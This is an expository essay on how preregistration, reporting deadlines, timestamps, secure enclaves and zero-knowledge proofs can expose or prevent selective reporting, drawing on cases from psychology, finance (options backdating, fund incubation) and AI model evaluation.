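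A second way to game preregistration is to register many versions of a plan. Someone could privately file 20 AsPredicted plans, each naming a different outcome, run one experiment and publish only the plan that matched a significant result. If the treatment were useless and the outcomes unrelated, this would work 64% of the time, the same rate as with no plan. A registry that makes every entry public would let readers find the other 19, but only if they searched. Even honest registrants can leave conflicting records. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period.

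A single vague entry allows something similar. If a psychologist registers that a treatment will "improve wellbeing", they could claim confirmation from any of a dozen questionnaires. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study of 195 pre-analysis plans in economics and political science, which concluded that the plans were not detailed enough to serve their purpose.

Finally, authors can file a good plan and then not follow it. Claesen and colleagues analyzed 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that none had kept fully to its plan. Departures are often sensible, and the harm comes from hiding them. Van den Akker's team, for instance, dropped one class of hypotheses from their main comparison after registering. They disclosed and explained the change, and reported the results with and without those hypotheses, which were almost identical. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis*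 criticizes journals for routinely awarding preregistration badges to papers with undisclosed departures.

### A paper about rigour

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper that seemed to settle the argument in favour of registration. John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had made 16 new discoveries in social psychology and related fields using large samples, preregistration and open methods. When the laboratories repeated their own and each other's experiments, 86% of the attempts succeeded. Earlier projects that repeated published work had succeeded about half the time, and a later one, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), confirmed 55% of 274 claims. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the 2023 paper, presented its result in *the reforms are working* as evidence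 that rigorous methods lead to high replicability.

The paper stated that the authors had preregistered all their analyses, and it gave a link. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, followed it and could not find the main analysis in the plan. In the statistics blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, the computer scientist Jessica (2023) describes a search through the project's dated files on the OSF. The project had analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither described how the team would measure replicability. The files with the published analysis appeared about a year after the second plan.

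According to the critics' published reply, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the old plans showed that the team had originally set out to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The experiments did not support that idea, and the team moved most of those results to a supplement. The measure of replicability that replaced them was generous because it included laboratories' repeats of their own work.

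The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper on 24 September 2024. Its notice cited the false statement about preregistration and the choice of measures "with knowledge of the data". The researchers accepted that they had wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but disputed the other concerns. Jessica (2024), who had by then served as a reviewer in the investigation, also reported in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* finding plans for only a handful of the pilot studies, and noted that earlier reviewers had asked about the pilots.

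*An own-goal in replication science* (2024), a post on an economics blog, observes that the registration revealed the change of purpose. Without the dated files, the critics could have questioned the paper's reasoning but could hardly have proved that its authors had changed their question. Yet the paper had linked to the registration all along, and the journal published it anyway. The retraction removed one piece of evidence that rigorous methods work, but it does not show whether they do.

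### Do readers trust registered studies more?

Jessica suspected that the reviewers had not looked for the plan because the authors were so well known. If a mention of preregistration is enough to reassure readers, authors can benefit from the claim without preregistering.

Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, tried to measure this reassurance. They emailed about 9,000 psychology researchers and asked them to read about an invented experiment in which caffeine made people worse at mentally rotating shapes. Some read that the author had posted a plan beforehand, others that a journal had approved the study in advance, and the rest that the paper mentioned no plan. The text also described the author as either a past collaborator or a stranger. Participants rated their trust in the result from 1 to 9.

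Of the 654 people who finished, 445 failed a check on whether they had noticed what the text said about the plan and the author. That left 209, and only 24 of them had read about a posted plan. The evidence slightly favoured registration making no difference but was too weak to be conclusive. A smaller pilot had found a strong effect. Among all 654, trust averaged 4.9 without a plan, 5.3 with one and 5.2 for a Registered Report, so any effect was probably small. Participants read about the plan before a page of scientific detail and could not go back, so many may have forgotten it.

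Most of the readers missed the sentence about the plan, and this may be the more useful finding. Busy readers who overlook such a sentence are unlikely to open the plan and compare it with the paper. Researchers are more favourable to preregistration when asked directly. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* cites work by Alister and colleagues, whose respondents said they would be more confident in a finding if its authors had used practices such as preregistration. But people who know that an experimenter is interested in good practice may say what sounds responsible.

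Evidence from economics and psychology suggests that a registration number alone is very little reason to trust a study more. A detailed plan is a better reason, particularly if somebody has checked the paper against it. For a Registered Report, the journal does that check.

### Does registration punish exploration?

Many scientists worry that registering plans discourages discovery. Some of the best findings are accidents, and a researcher who has registered a plan to test one idea may ignore a more interesting one in her data, or find that reviewers distrust it because she didn't predict it. Field and colleagues collected such complaints, including that registration restricts authors' freedom and takes too long.

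Supporters of registration usually reply that researchers can still explore, as long as they label what they find as unplanned. CONSORT allows trial teams to change outcomes if they report the change, and Registered Reports can include unplanned analyses at the end. In the heart trials, the 12 teams whose drugs helped on some other measure could still publish that finding as a lead for the next trial, but they could not present it as the result of the trial's planned test. The distinction matters because a pattern that someone notices in a dataset will nearly always look significant in that same dataset, and only new data can show whether it is real.

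Some evidence suggests that studies planned in advance are no less original. In an experiment described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about equal for novelty and creativity. The comparison covers only studies that somebody thought suitable for the format, so it cannot show which projects researchers abandoned because they did not fit.

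The objection that preregistration takes time is harder to dismiss. Brodeur and colleagues note that experiments in economics often have many outcomes and run for years in unstable places, so a complete plan takes a lot of work and events may still make it unworkable. The burden is heaviest for junior researchers without assistants. Brodeur and colleagues mention a proposal by other economists that would ease this burden. The team would post a short public report of every result promised in the plan, then write its main paper about whatever proved most interesting. Anyone could compare the two, and the same arrangement would suit AI researchers who preregister experiments on models.

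## Rewritten records and reporting deadlines in finance

Goldacre's team needed hours to compare each medical trial with its registered plan. Researchers in finance can test a dated claim more easily, because markets record a price for every listed share on every trading day and a company cannot change those prices afterwards. Economists have used these prices to study backdating, silent editing and selective disclosure.

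### Options dated with hindsight

A stock option is a right to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. American companies usually set that price at the market price on the day they grant the option, so the option's value depends on the grant date. Suppose a company gives its chief executive options on 100,000 shares when the price is $50. If she uses them when the price reaches $60, she gains $1 million. If the shares cost $40 three weeks before the grant, and the company pretends it granted the options then, she gains $2 million instead.

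The company could openly give her more options or a lower exercise price, but a false date avoids several problems. The company's option plan limits how many options it can award, and shareholders dislike discounts for executives. Under the accounting rules of the time, the company had to record an expense for options granted at a discount but not for those granted at the market price. A discount could also cost the company a tax deduction.

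In *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*, Lie (2005) examined 5,977 option grants to chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 2002. Some companies grant options on the same date every year, which leaves little room to choose a favourable day, so Lie concentrated on 1,668 grants that did not fall near the anniversary of the last one. He compared each share's return with the return predicted from the wider market's movements. The shares did about 3% worse than predicted over the 30 trading days before these grants, 2% better over the next ten days, and almost another 2% better over the following twenty. Around grants with a regular date, the fall and the rise relative to prediction were only about 1% each.

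Earlier researchers had noticed that share prices rose after option grants and thought that executives arranged to receive options just before good news. Lie suggested that companies were choosing the grant date afterwards. Anyone looking back at a price chart can find the lowest point, and the price will always have fallen before it and risen after it.

Under both explanations, a company's shares would do unusually well after a grant. To separate them, Lie looked at the part of each share's return that came from movements in the whole market. Executives may know that their own company is about to announce good results, but they are unlikely to know that the market will rise next week. Yet this part of the return was also unusually low before the grants and unusually high after them. Unless executives could predict the market from week to week, somebody chose at least some of the grant dates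 afterwards.

Lie could not rule out that they had this ability, and his method showed that backdating was happening but not which companies did it. Evidence about individual companies came from investigators. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleged that an administrator at the software company Peregrine Systems had looked back over the weeks between board meetings and picked the day with the lowest share price. Investigators also identified 49 backdated grants at Mercury Interactive.

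### Two business days

Until August 2002, an executive could wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the SEC. A grant in January could therefore stay unreported for more than a year, which left plenty of time to choose its date afterwards. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and from 29 August 2002 executives had to report each grant within two business days. The SEC publishes the report a day after receiving it.

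The new rule should have made the pattern in share prices much weaker if companies had been backdating, but should have made little difference if executives had simply been good at timing real grants. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, tested this on 3,735 grants from the 27 months after the change, again excluding grants made on a regular date. They compared the larger companies in this group with similar companies between January 2000 and August 2002.

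Before the rule, shares did 5.6% worse than predicted in the 30 trading days up to a grant and 3.7% better in the 30 days after it. Under the rule, they did 1.0% worse before a grant and 1.0% better after it. The average unusual gain on the day after a grant fell from 1.26% to 0.27%. The pattern had been growing stronger for a decade, and Heron and Lie estimate that about 80% of it disappeared under the rule.

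They then sorted all the new grants by how long the executive took to report them. The figures are average returns compared with predicted returns.

| Report reached the SEC | Grants | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| After two days | 1,857 | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| After three days | 546 | −1.8% | +2.6% |
| Later than that | 663 | −3.1% | +7.3% |

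The pattern is absent where companies had almost no time to backdate and strongest where they had the most time. When executives reported a grant two days after it was made, nearly all the clear price movements fell within a few days of the grant, as one would expect if companies could backdate by only two days.

Heron and Lie also considered whether the scandals had made executives more careful. That could have contributed to the fall in 2002, but it does not explain why grants that executives reported late still showed a strong pattern while those they reported at once showed none. Nor does skilful timing of real grants, because an executive who receives options just before good news profits equally whether she reports them the same day or a month later.

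Executives chose when to report, so the companies that reported promptly may have been the more honest ones. The table comparing companies by reporting delay therefore cannot show that a late filer would have behaved better if forced to file sooner. The comparison before and after August 2002 helps because the law changed the deadline for everybody on the same day. Together, the two comparisons make a much stronger case than the heart trials, where registration arrived gradually and alongside other changes.

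The 80% figure applies only to larger companies. Smaller companies' shares still did 3.9% better than predicted in the 30 days after a grant, about as much as larger companies' shares had before the rule. Heron and Lie had no earlier figures for small companies, so they could not tell how much the rule had changed those companies' behaviour. They point out that small companies' share prices tend to vary more, which makes backdating more profitable.

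Executives reported 21% of the grants after the deadline, even though the form takes little time to fill in. Another later comparison, *Stock Option Grants*, found that investors could earn an abnormal return of 6% in the 30 days after an executive's grant before the 2002 rule, 2.4% after it, and 1.2% after further disclosure rules in 2006. A deadline cannot remove all of this gain, because a company can still make a correctly dated grant the day before it announces good news.

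The SEC's filing date serves as a timestamp. The company still supplies the grant date, but that date can't be false by more than the time between it and the filing.

### The analysts' changing records

Brokerage firms employ analysts to recommend which shares to buy or sell. Thomson Financial, a data company, collected these recommendations in a database called I/B/E/S, which investors and researchers used to check how good the analysts had been. The records went back to 1993, and users reasonably assumed that past entries would not change.

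*Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compares seven copies of the whole database, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. It matches entries by broker, company and date, and checks each copy against the next over the years that both cover. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the entries differed. The 2004 copy held 450,225 recommendations, and 97,582 of them were different in the next download, in December 2005.

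Across all the copies, Ljungqvist and colleagues counted 131,413 deleted recommendations, 74,214 added ones and 15,828 whose rating had changed, for example from "buy" to "hold". In another 23,838 cases, the recommendation remained but the analyst's name was missing. Bold recommendations, which differed sharply from what other analysts were advising, were more likely to change than ordinary ones.

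Economists often use such records to test whether some analysts are consistently better than others. A standard test ranks analysts by how well shares performed around their upgrades and downgrades over six months, then checks whether the top fifth still beat the bottom fifth in the next six. In a corrected version of the database, the top fifth did better by about 2.5 percentage points over the five days around each new recommendation. The gap was about half a point wider in the 2002 copy, which overstated the persistence of skill by 20%. The overstatement was 15% in the 2001 copy and 7.5% in the 2004 copy.

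Some errors made the analysts look worse. In the 2004 copy, shares rose by an average of 2.3% in the three days around an upgrade, while the corrected figure was 3.0%. In every version, analysts who had done well tended to keep doing well, so the changes affected the size of the result but not its direction.

*Data Shenanigans*, a short blog post (Zachar 2006), summarised an early draft of the study as evidence that somebody had removed analysts' names from nearly 20,000 records, mostly those of their worst recommendations. The suspicion was natural, because removing the name from a bad recommendation makes the analyst's record look better. The published version reports a more innocent explanation from Thomson.

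Each brokerage firm has its own terms for rating stocks, and Thomson used a table to translate them into a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). When a firm changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk would sometimes overwrite the old term when adding the new one. The next time Thomson generated the database, the computer could not translate the firm's old "market perform" ratings and left them out. They came back if somebody restored the term. In September 2001, 1,716 recommendations from one firm vanished this way and did not reappear until November 2002. Thomson apparently did not tell its subscribers.

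According to Thomson, the names disappeared because staff reorganised a separate table of which analyst covered which company. Most of the altered ratings changed because some brokerage firms moved from a five-point scale to a simpler one and asked Thomson to convert their old ratings too. The firms may have had a sensible reason to want a consistent scale, but the database then showed ratings that nobody had given investors at the time.

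Thomson repaired the translation process in 2007 and restored missing names and recommendations. That May, it sent selected clients confidential guidance about the problem. The 2007 version still contained the converted ratings, so Ljungqvist and colleagues reversed those changes to get a baseline for their comparisons. Thomson then planned a version showing the ratings as brokers had originally issued them.

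Carelessness can therefore produce the same misleading record as dishonesty, and users could not have detected either from a single copy. The study was possible because the researchers had copies from before and after the changes, but they would have missed any error that Thomson made and corrected between two downloads. If Thomson had published a hash of each version, users could have noticed a change at once, but they would have needed the old copy to see what had changed.

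### Funds that the public never saw

A company that sells mutual funds can start several with its own money, run them privately for a few years and open only some of them to the public. The industry calls this incubation. The opened funds already have a record of good returns, and their advertisements need not mention the funds that closed.

Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk and attracted more money when they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared. According to the Darden School of Business' *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, almost a quarter of the new funds that Evans studied from 1996 to 2005 had started this way. "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit," Evans said. One company incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into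 that fund, but its performance was mediocre after it opened to the public.

The private funds were hard to find because they usually had no ticker symbol and did not appear in commercial databases. But US rules required the companies to keep the funds' histories in their SEC filings. A companion paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans 2009), explains the search. If a fund's returns began long before a database first listed it, someone had added the earlier figures afterward. If the filings also showed that the fund company had owned more than a quarter of the shares during that gap, Evans treated the fund as incubated. Evans then searched the same companies' filings for funds that had closed while the company was still a main owner.

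The search found 172 incubated funds that had opened to the public and 55 that had closed without opening. During incubation, the opened funds had earned 1.31% a month and the closed ones 0.18%. After adjustment for risk, the two groups did not clearly differ, which suggests that companies chose funds with high returns without much regard to whether skill had produced them. However, only 20 of the closed funds had enough data for the main adjustments, so a real difference could have gone undetected. The search would also have missed any company that incubated funds and opened none.

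Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the incubated funds that companies opened to the public had performed badly in private. Companies tended to open these funds in categories that were attracting a lot of money. On average, incubated funds still looked better than other funds, so an investor comparing published records would have been misled.

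Researchers can remove the bias from fund records by ignoring returns from before a fund received its ticker symbol or passed a certain age. Investors could do the same, and Evans would rather teach them to do so than add regulation. *Star Creation* argues instead that the SEC should deal with incubation, partly because some companies subsidise a fund while it is private and stop after opening it to the public. Even effective rules for mutual funds may push the practice elsewhere, since Evans found that some managers had taken it to hedge funds and other private vehicles.

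### Claims without a market price

All of these studies relied on prices from outside the organisation under suspicion. If an AI developer backdates a safety report, economists cannot detect it from a dip in a share price. Lie also needed thousands of grants to see the pattern and still could not identify the culprits, while a developer may publish only a few safety reports a year.

Prices also showed quickly whether apparent skill was real. Evans could track a fund's returns after it opened, and a buy recommendation can be scored within days. A forecast about AI risk may take years to resolve, and someone who has revealed one impressive forecast might not have to make another testable one for a decade.

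A reporting deadline can work without a market. Heron and Lie needed prices to measure its effect, but executives lost the opportunity to backdate because they had to report to the SEC within two days. A regulator could require AI developers to deposit a salted hash of each safety test result with an outside body within two business days of finishing the test. The body could publish the date of each deposit so that readers could be more sceptical of late results. The rule would have to define when a test is finished, since a developer could otherwise keep calling it unfinished until it got a score it liked. It would also need penalties, because a fifth of the executives' reports were late even under federal law.

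Comparing saved copies works as well for AI policies and test reports as for analysts' recommendations, if outsiders save them often enough. Hidden results are harder to find. Evans could count the closed funds only because their owners had to file records of funds that nobody else could buy. A duty to log each safety test before running it would give outsiders the same kind of record.

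## Tests of registered and attested AI evaluations

If AI developers had to log each safety test before running it, the log would need to specify the date, how the test will be run and which model will be tested. Otherwise, a tester could repeat the test for pennies, change its settings each time and publish a single result. Researchers have measured how much a tester can change a result when these details aren't fixed, and have built prototypes that fix some of them.

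### 2,430 versions of one experiment

People who have just seen a number tend to make estimates closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A researcher testing whether AI language models do the same must decide which model to ask, how to word the question and what to do with absurd answers. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran one such experiment in every combination of a few reasonable choices: nine models, three sets of background instructions, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outlying answers, for a total of 2,430 versions.

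Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means that the anchor had no effect and a positive number means that answers moved towards it. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore report that AI models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from the anchor, with a defensible design each time. She could also report the same effect in three models from different companies, and readers might take the agreement as a check on the result when she had simply picked those three out of nine.

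Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and draws no conclusion about anchoring. Some of the spread is probably noise, since each version uses only one question and a model's answers vary from run to run. A reader still can't tell whether a published result reflects a real effect, a lucky run or a search through many versions. Psychologists who study people can also vary their designs, but they have to recruit and pay participants for every new version.

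Evaluators still have choices to make after the model has answered. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, rescored the same saved answers from two systems that extract facts from documents. Researchers in this field often compare how well a system finds facts stated in one sentence with how well it finds facts spread over several, and treat a small gap as a sign of ability. On 498 documents, one system's gap was 3.1 points larger than the other's. When Lu and colleagues switched to a corrected answer key, the difference became half a point in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Most of the 13 reversals they found came instead from changing the level of confidence at which a system counts as having found a fact.

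Published reports rarely contain enough detail to check such choices. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results on 5,816 models for *Evaluation Cards*. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

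### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site calculates a score for each model from the votes, and companies advertise their places in the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of their models at once and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no academic laboratory that had tested any.

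Publishing the best of 27 scores would exaggerate a model's ability even if all 27 versions were equally good. Each score is the version's true ability plus an error that depends on which voters judged it. These errors roughly follow a bell curve, and the standard error measures their typical size. Each score has about a 97.4% chance of being less than 1.95 standard errors too high. The chance that all 27 are below that limit is 0.974²⁷, or about half. So about half the time the best score is at least 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is 2.0 standard errors too high.

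Singh and colleagues showed how large these errors can be by entering two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical models would be about 22 points too high on average.

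Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they can't say how much Meta gained. Their simulation doesn't settle it either, because they report a benefit of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had models in the same ranking, and they disclose this. None of this affects the argument about luck, which depends only on the scores containing errors and the company being free to choose among them.

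"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many versions of a model a company can test at once, for example to three. The site could also score the chosen version again using only new votes, so that its final score would not include the lucky votes that helped it get chosen.

In safety tests, the incentive is often the opposite. A developer that wants to show its model can't help build a weapon would prefer the lowest of 27 scores, which would on average be two standard errors too low.

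### What a plan has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a registration form for experiments on AI models. Some of its fields come from psychology, but most cover choices that don't arise with human participants.

| What the researcher files | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, and the date of access or a hash of the model file | Switching models after seeing a result |
| Randomness settings, and limits on length, time and retries | Giving one condition more room to think |
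| Every prompt, word for word | Rewording until the expected answer appears |
| How many prompts and models she tried beforehand | Hiding the search that produced the plan |
| The main outcome, the statistical test and the treatment of refusals | Dropping the answers that spoil the result |
| Every variant she will try, with a commitment to report them all | Testing six models and reporting three |
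| A statement that data collection has not begun | Registering a result she already has |

The form also allows plans that depend on early results, if the researcher writes the rule down first. For example, she might commit to adding 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to the background text if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right.

The economist John Horton and co-authors have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to register, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. Publishing the code doesn't replace registration, since it lets others repeat the reported version but doesn't reveal the abandoned ones.

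Horton's objection has more force against the last line of the form, which states that no data exist, because nobody checks it. A researcher can run an AI experiment in an afternoon, file a plan that fits the result and run everything again, without leaving the hospital records that a drug trial would. Vaccaro concedes that the statement doesn't guarantee compliance and relies on the damage a lie would do to a researcher's reputation. The history of earlier attempts also depends on the researcher's honesty. Companies that sell access to AI models could help, because their billing records show when a customer began using a model and how much she used it, and she can't edit them.

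### Rules committed before the run

Many AI researchers now skip registries and rely on git, which programmers use to save successive versions of their work. Git stores each version, called a commit, under a hash calculated from its contents, its date and the hash of the previous commit. As in Haber and Stornetta's chain of customers, changing an old commit changes every later hash. But the date comes from the researcher's own computer, whose clock she can set to any time, and she can rebuild the whole history with new hashes if no outsider has a copy.

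Several studies from 2026 used git to date their plans. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls the git date on its plans an "immutable mark", which is an overstatement because git dates can be changed. Its researchers had also written a program to block publication of any paper without an earlier plan, but found no evidence that anyone had ever switched it on. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), on a robot's learned model of its surroundings, gives the time between each decision rule and the first data that tested it, such as 1.3, 5.1 and 13.3 hours. It also discloses that somebody once rewrote the project's git history, which changed the hashes of two commits cited in the paper. The rewrite may have been harmless, but an outsider who never saw the original history can't rule out that it moved a rule ahead of its data.

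Others are more careful about the word "preregistered". *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) explains that it means local files with recorded dates and SHA-256 hashes, with no outside registry involved. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls its plan, which it dates to two days before the run, "self-asserted" until an archive makes the record available to outsiders. For the larger follow-up study, the plan is to stamp the hash with a public service such as OpenTimestamps before the run. That would take a few minutes, and the other projects could have done it too.

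A timestamp on the plan can't show that the researcher ran the experiment afterwards. To show that, the results must include something from the plan. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, did this automatically. Bronder committed the rules for a set of tests at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July 2026, and the main run started 18 seconds later. The log of that run contains the hash of the commit and a note that nobody had altered the files since. Nobody could have known the hash before the commit, so a genuine log must be later than the rules.

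This is better evidence than two dates from the same computer, but the researcher still produces the log. Bronder argues that forging the order would mean fabricating hours of output running to millions of tokens. Inventing a log from nothing would require that, but someone could instead edit the hash in an old log or run the experiment twice. Bronder also discloses that the rules for the first set of tests date from the middle of its run, though before anyone had read the results, and that a side experiment ran with uncommitted changes in its files.

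A gap of only 18 seconds between recording a rule and getting its first result is weak evidence that the researcher had already run the test. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) lists several rules whose first results came within minutes, and explains that the code was ready and only the rule remained to be written. A researcher who had already seen the answer could also record the rule and wait two days, so none of these records can rule out earlier runs.

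*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered a test of models that had not yet been released. The researchers first ran 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, the configurations, the exclusion rules and the criteria for future models, which had to be mid-range conversational models from four named companies, released after that date. Six models qualified, starting with Grok 4.20, and the researchers tested all of them. Unless they had early access to an unreleased model, they could not have run the test before registering it.

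Developers could borrow the idea by filing a safety test plan before they finish training a model. They could still try the test on partly trained versions, but the final score would not exist when they wrote the plan.

Even a properly dated rule can be ambiguous. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applied a registered rule to 12 published claims about compressed AI models. The rule set a margin of two percentage points but allowed for a claim's own margin "when it states one". The researchers' first reading of this exception raised their headline count from one claim in 12 to five. A second ruling changed it to four, and that figure was public for ten days before they realised that no claim had stated a margin, so the exception never applied. They could see the mistake because they had frozen the rule's wording and recorded each later decision as a dated addition.

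Amendments can also pile up until a plan is hard to follow. Lu and colleagues openly recorded 147 of them, each with a date, and kept the predictions that failed, but a reader has to work through a long record to find out what the original plan ruled out. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) is easier to check. It has three amendments in a public chain of commits, and a table lists which results the researchers had not yet seen at each step. They made the first amendment because an AI provider refused one of the planned settings.

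### Which model did they test?

A plan and a log help only if the tested model is the one people use. On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini AI spends longer reasoning. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and did not mention a new underlying model. Google's existing model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 31.1%. Comparing a slow reasoning mode with an ordinary model exaggerates the jump, but it was large enough to raise the question of new safety tests, which Google's safety policy promised for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

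In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors such commitments, asked about these tests. A company spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the tests of that model applied. When asked again, the company said it had done additional tests that confirmed the upgrade was safe to launch.

A week later, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* introduced a new model as "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and lists the same 84.6% under the new name, dated February 2026. Google DeepMind published the new model's safety information that month in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

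The simplest reading is that people used the new model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the old one. The additional tests may well have covered the new model, and the spokesperson may have been misinformed. Outsiders could not check either possibility, because "Gemini 3 Deep Think" was a product name and Google could change which model it referred to.

A hash of the model file in both the test report and the launch announcement would have shown whether the two models were the same. But hashing only the model file would not be enough. If the spokesperson had been right and only the reasoning mode had changed, the two hashes would have been identical even though the system had become far better at hard puzzles. The hash also has to cover the instructions, tools and reasoning limits used with the model.

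Customers also can't verify such a hash, because they send questions to a company's computers and never receive the file. Singh and colleagues point out the same weakness in Chatbot Arena, where nothing guarantees that the ranked version is the one on sale.

### A test inside a secure chip

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed compartment whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program and data it used. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves for safety tests when the developer won't reveal its model and the auditor won't reveal its questions.

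1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and a hash of the software.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the statement. If the hash is the one they expect, the developer uses the key to send its model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test the same way.
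4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave sends it to a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave hashes the file and stops if the hash isn't the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model.

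With step 6 in place, a Deep Think customer could have checked whether the model answering her was the one Google had tested. The signed answers would also be useful as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could show a court that the model driving it had passed its audit.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud computers with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, which they compressed to fit in the enclave's limited memory. They gave it 500 questions from each of three tests and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

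| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model on the same kind of processor, no enclave | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU, mostly because it ran on an ordinary processor, which multiplied the price by 21.7. The enclave itself multiplied it by a further 2.2. At these speeds, a million-token test would take more than six days and cost $58, against about 80 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves to cost around five times as much as ordinary use, which a developer could easily afford for a safety test.

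The lower knowledge score comes mainly from compression and a shorter working memory. The same compressed model scored about as badly without the enclave, and the difference was smaller than the random variation between runs. In an optional first step of the protocol, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement linking the compressed file to the original. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. Testing the compressed model could therefore miss harmful capabilities of the full one.

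Everyone also has to trust the chip's maker, Amazon, because anybody with its signing key could attest to a test that never happened. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on such enclaves. Running the same audit on chips from different makers would let readers choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one chip could then expose the model.

### Proofs that need no special chip

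A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to AI tests. Its software turns the model into a list of equations that hold only if every step of the calculation is correct. The developer runs the model on each test question, then produces a short proof that the answer came from a model whose file has a particular hash. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. The proofs reveal the model's general design but keep its weights, the numbers that make it work, secret.

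The developer can publish the answers immediately and produce the proofs later, or only when someone demands them. Suppose a company secretly sends a tenth of its customers' questions to a cheaper model. A customer who demands proofs for 30 randomly chosen answers has a 96% chance of catching it, because the company can't prove that the cheaper model's answers came from the audited model. The company has to produce proofs for only a few answers, but a customer who never demands any gets no protection.

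The difficulty is the amount of computation, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token needs its own proof. South and colleagues got as far as small copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) calculates that proving one pass through the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in a single piece would take more than a billion equations. Wang therefore proves each layer separately and uses SHA-256 hashes to link the output of one layer to the input of the next.

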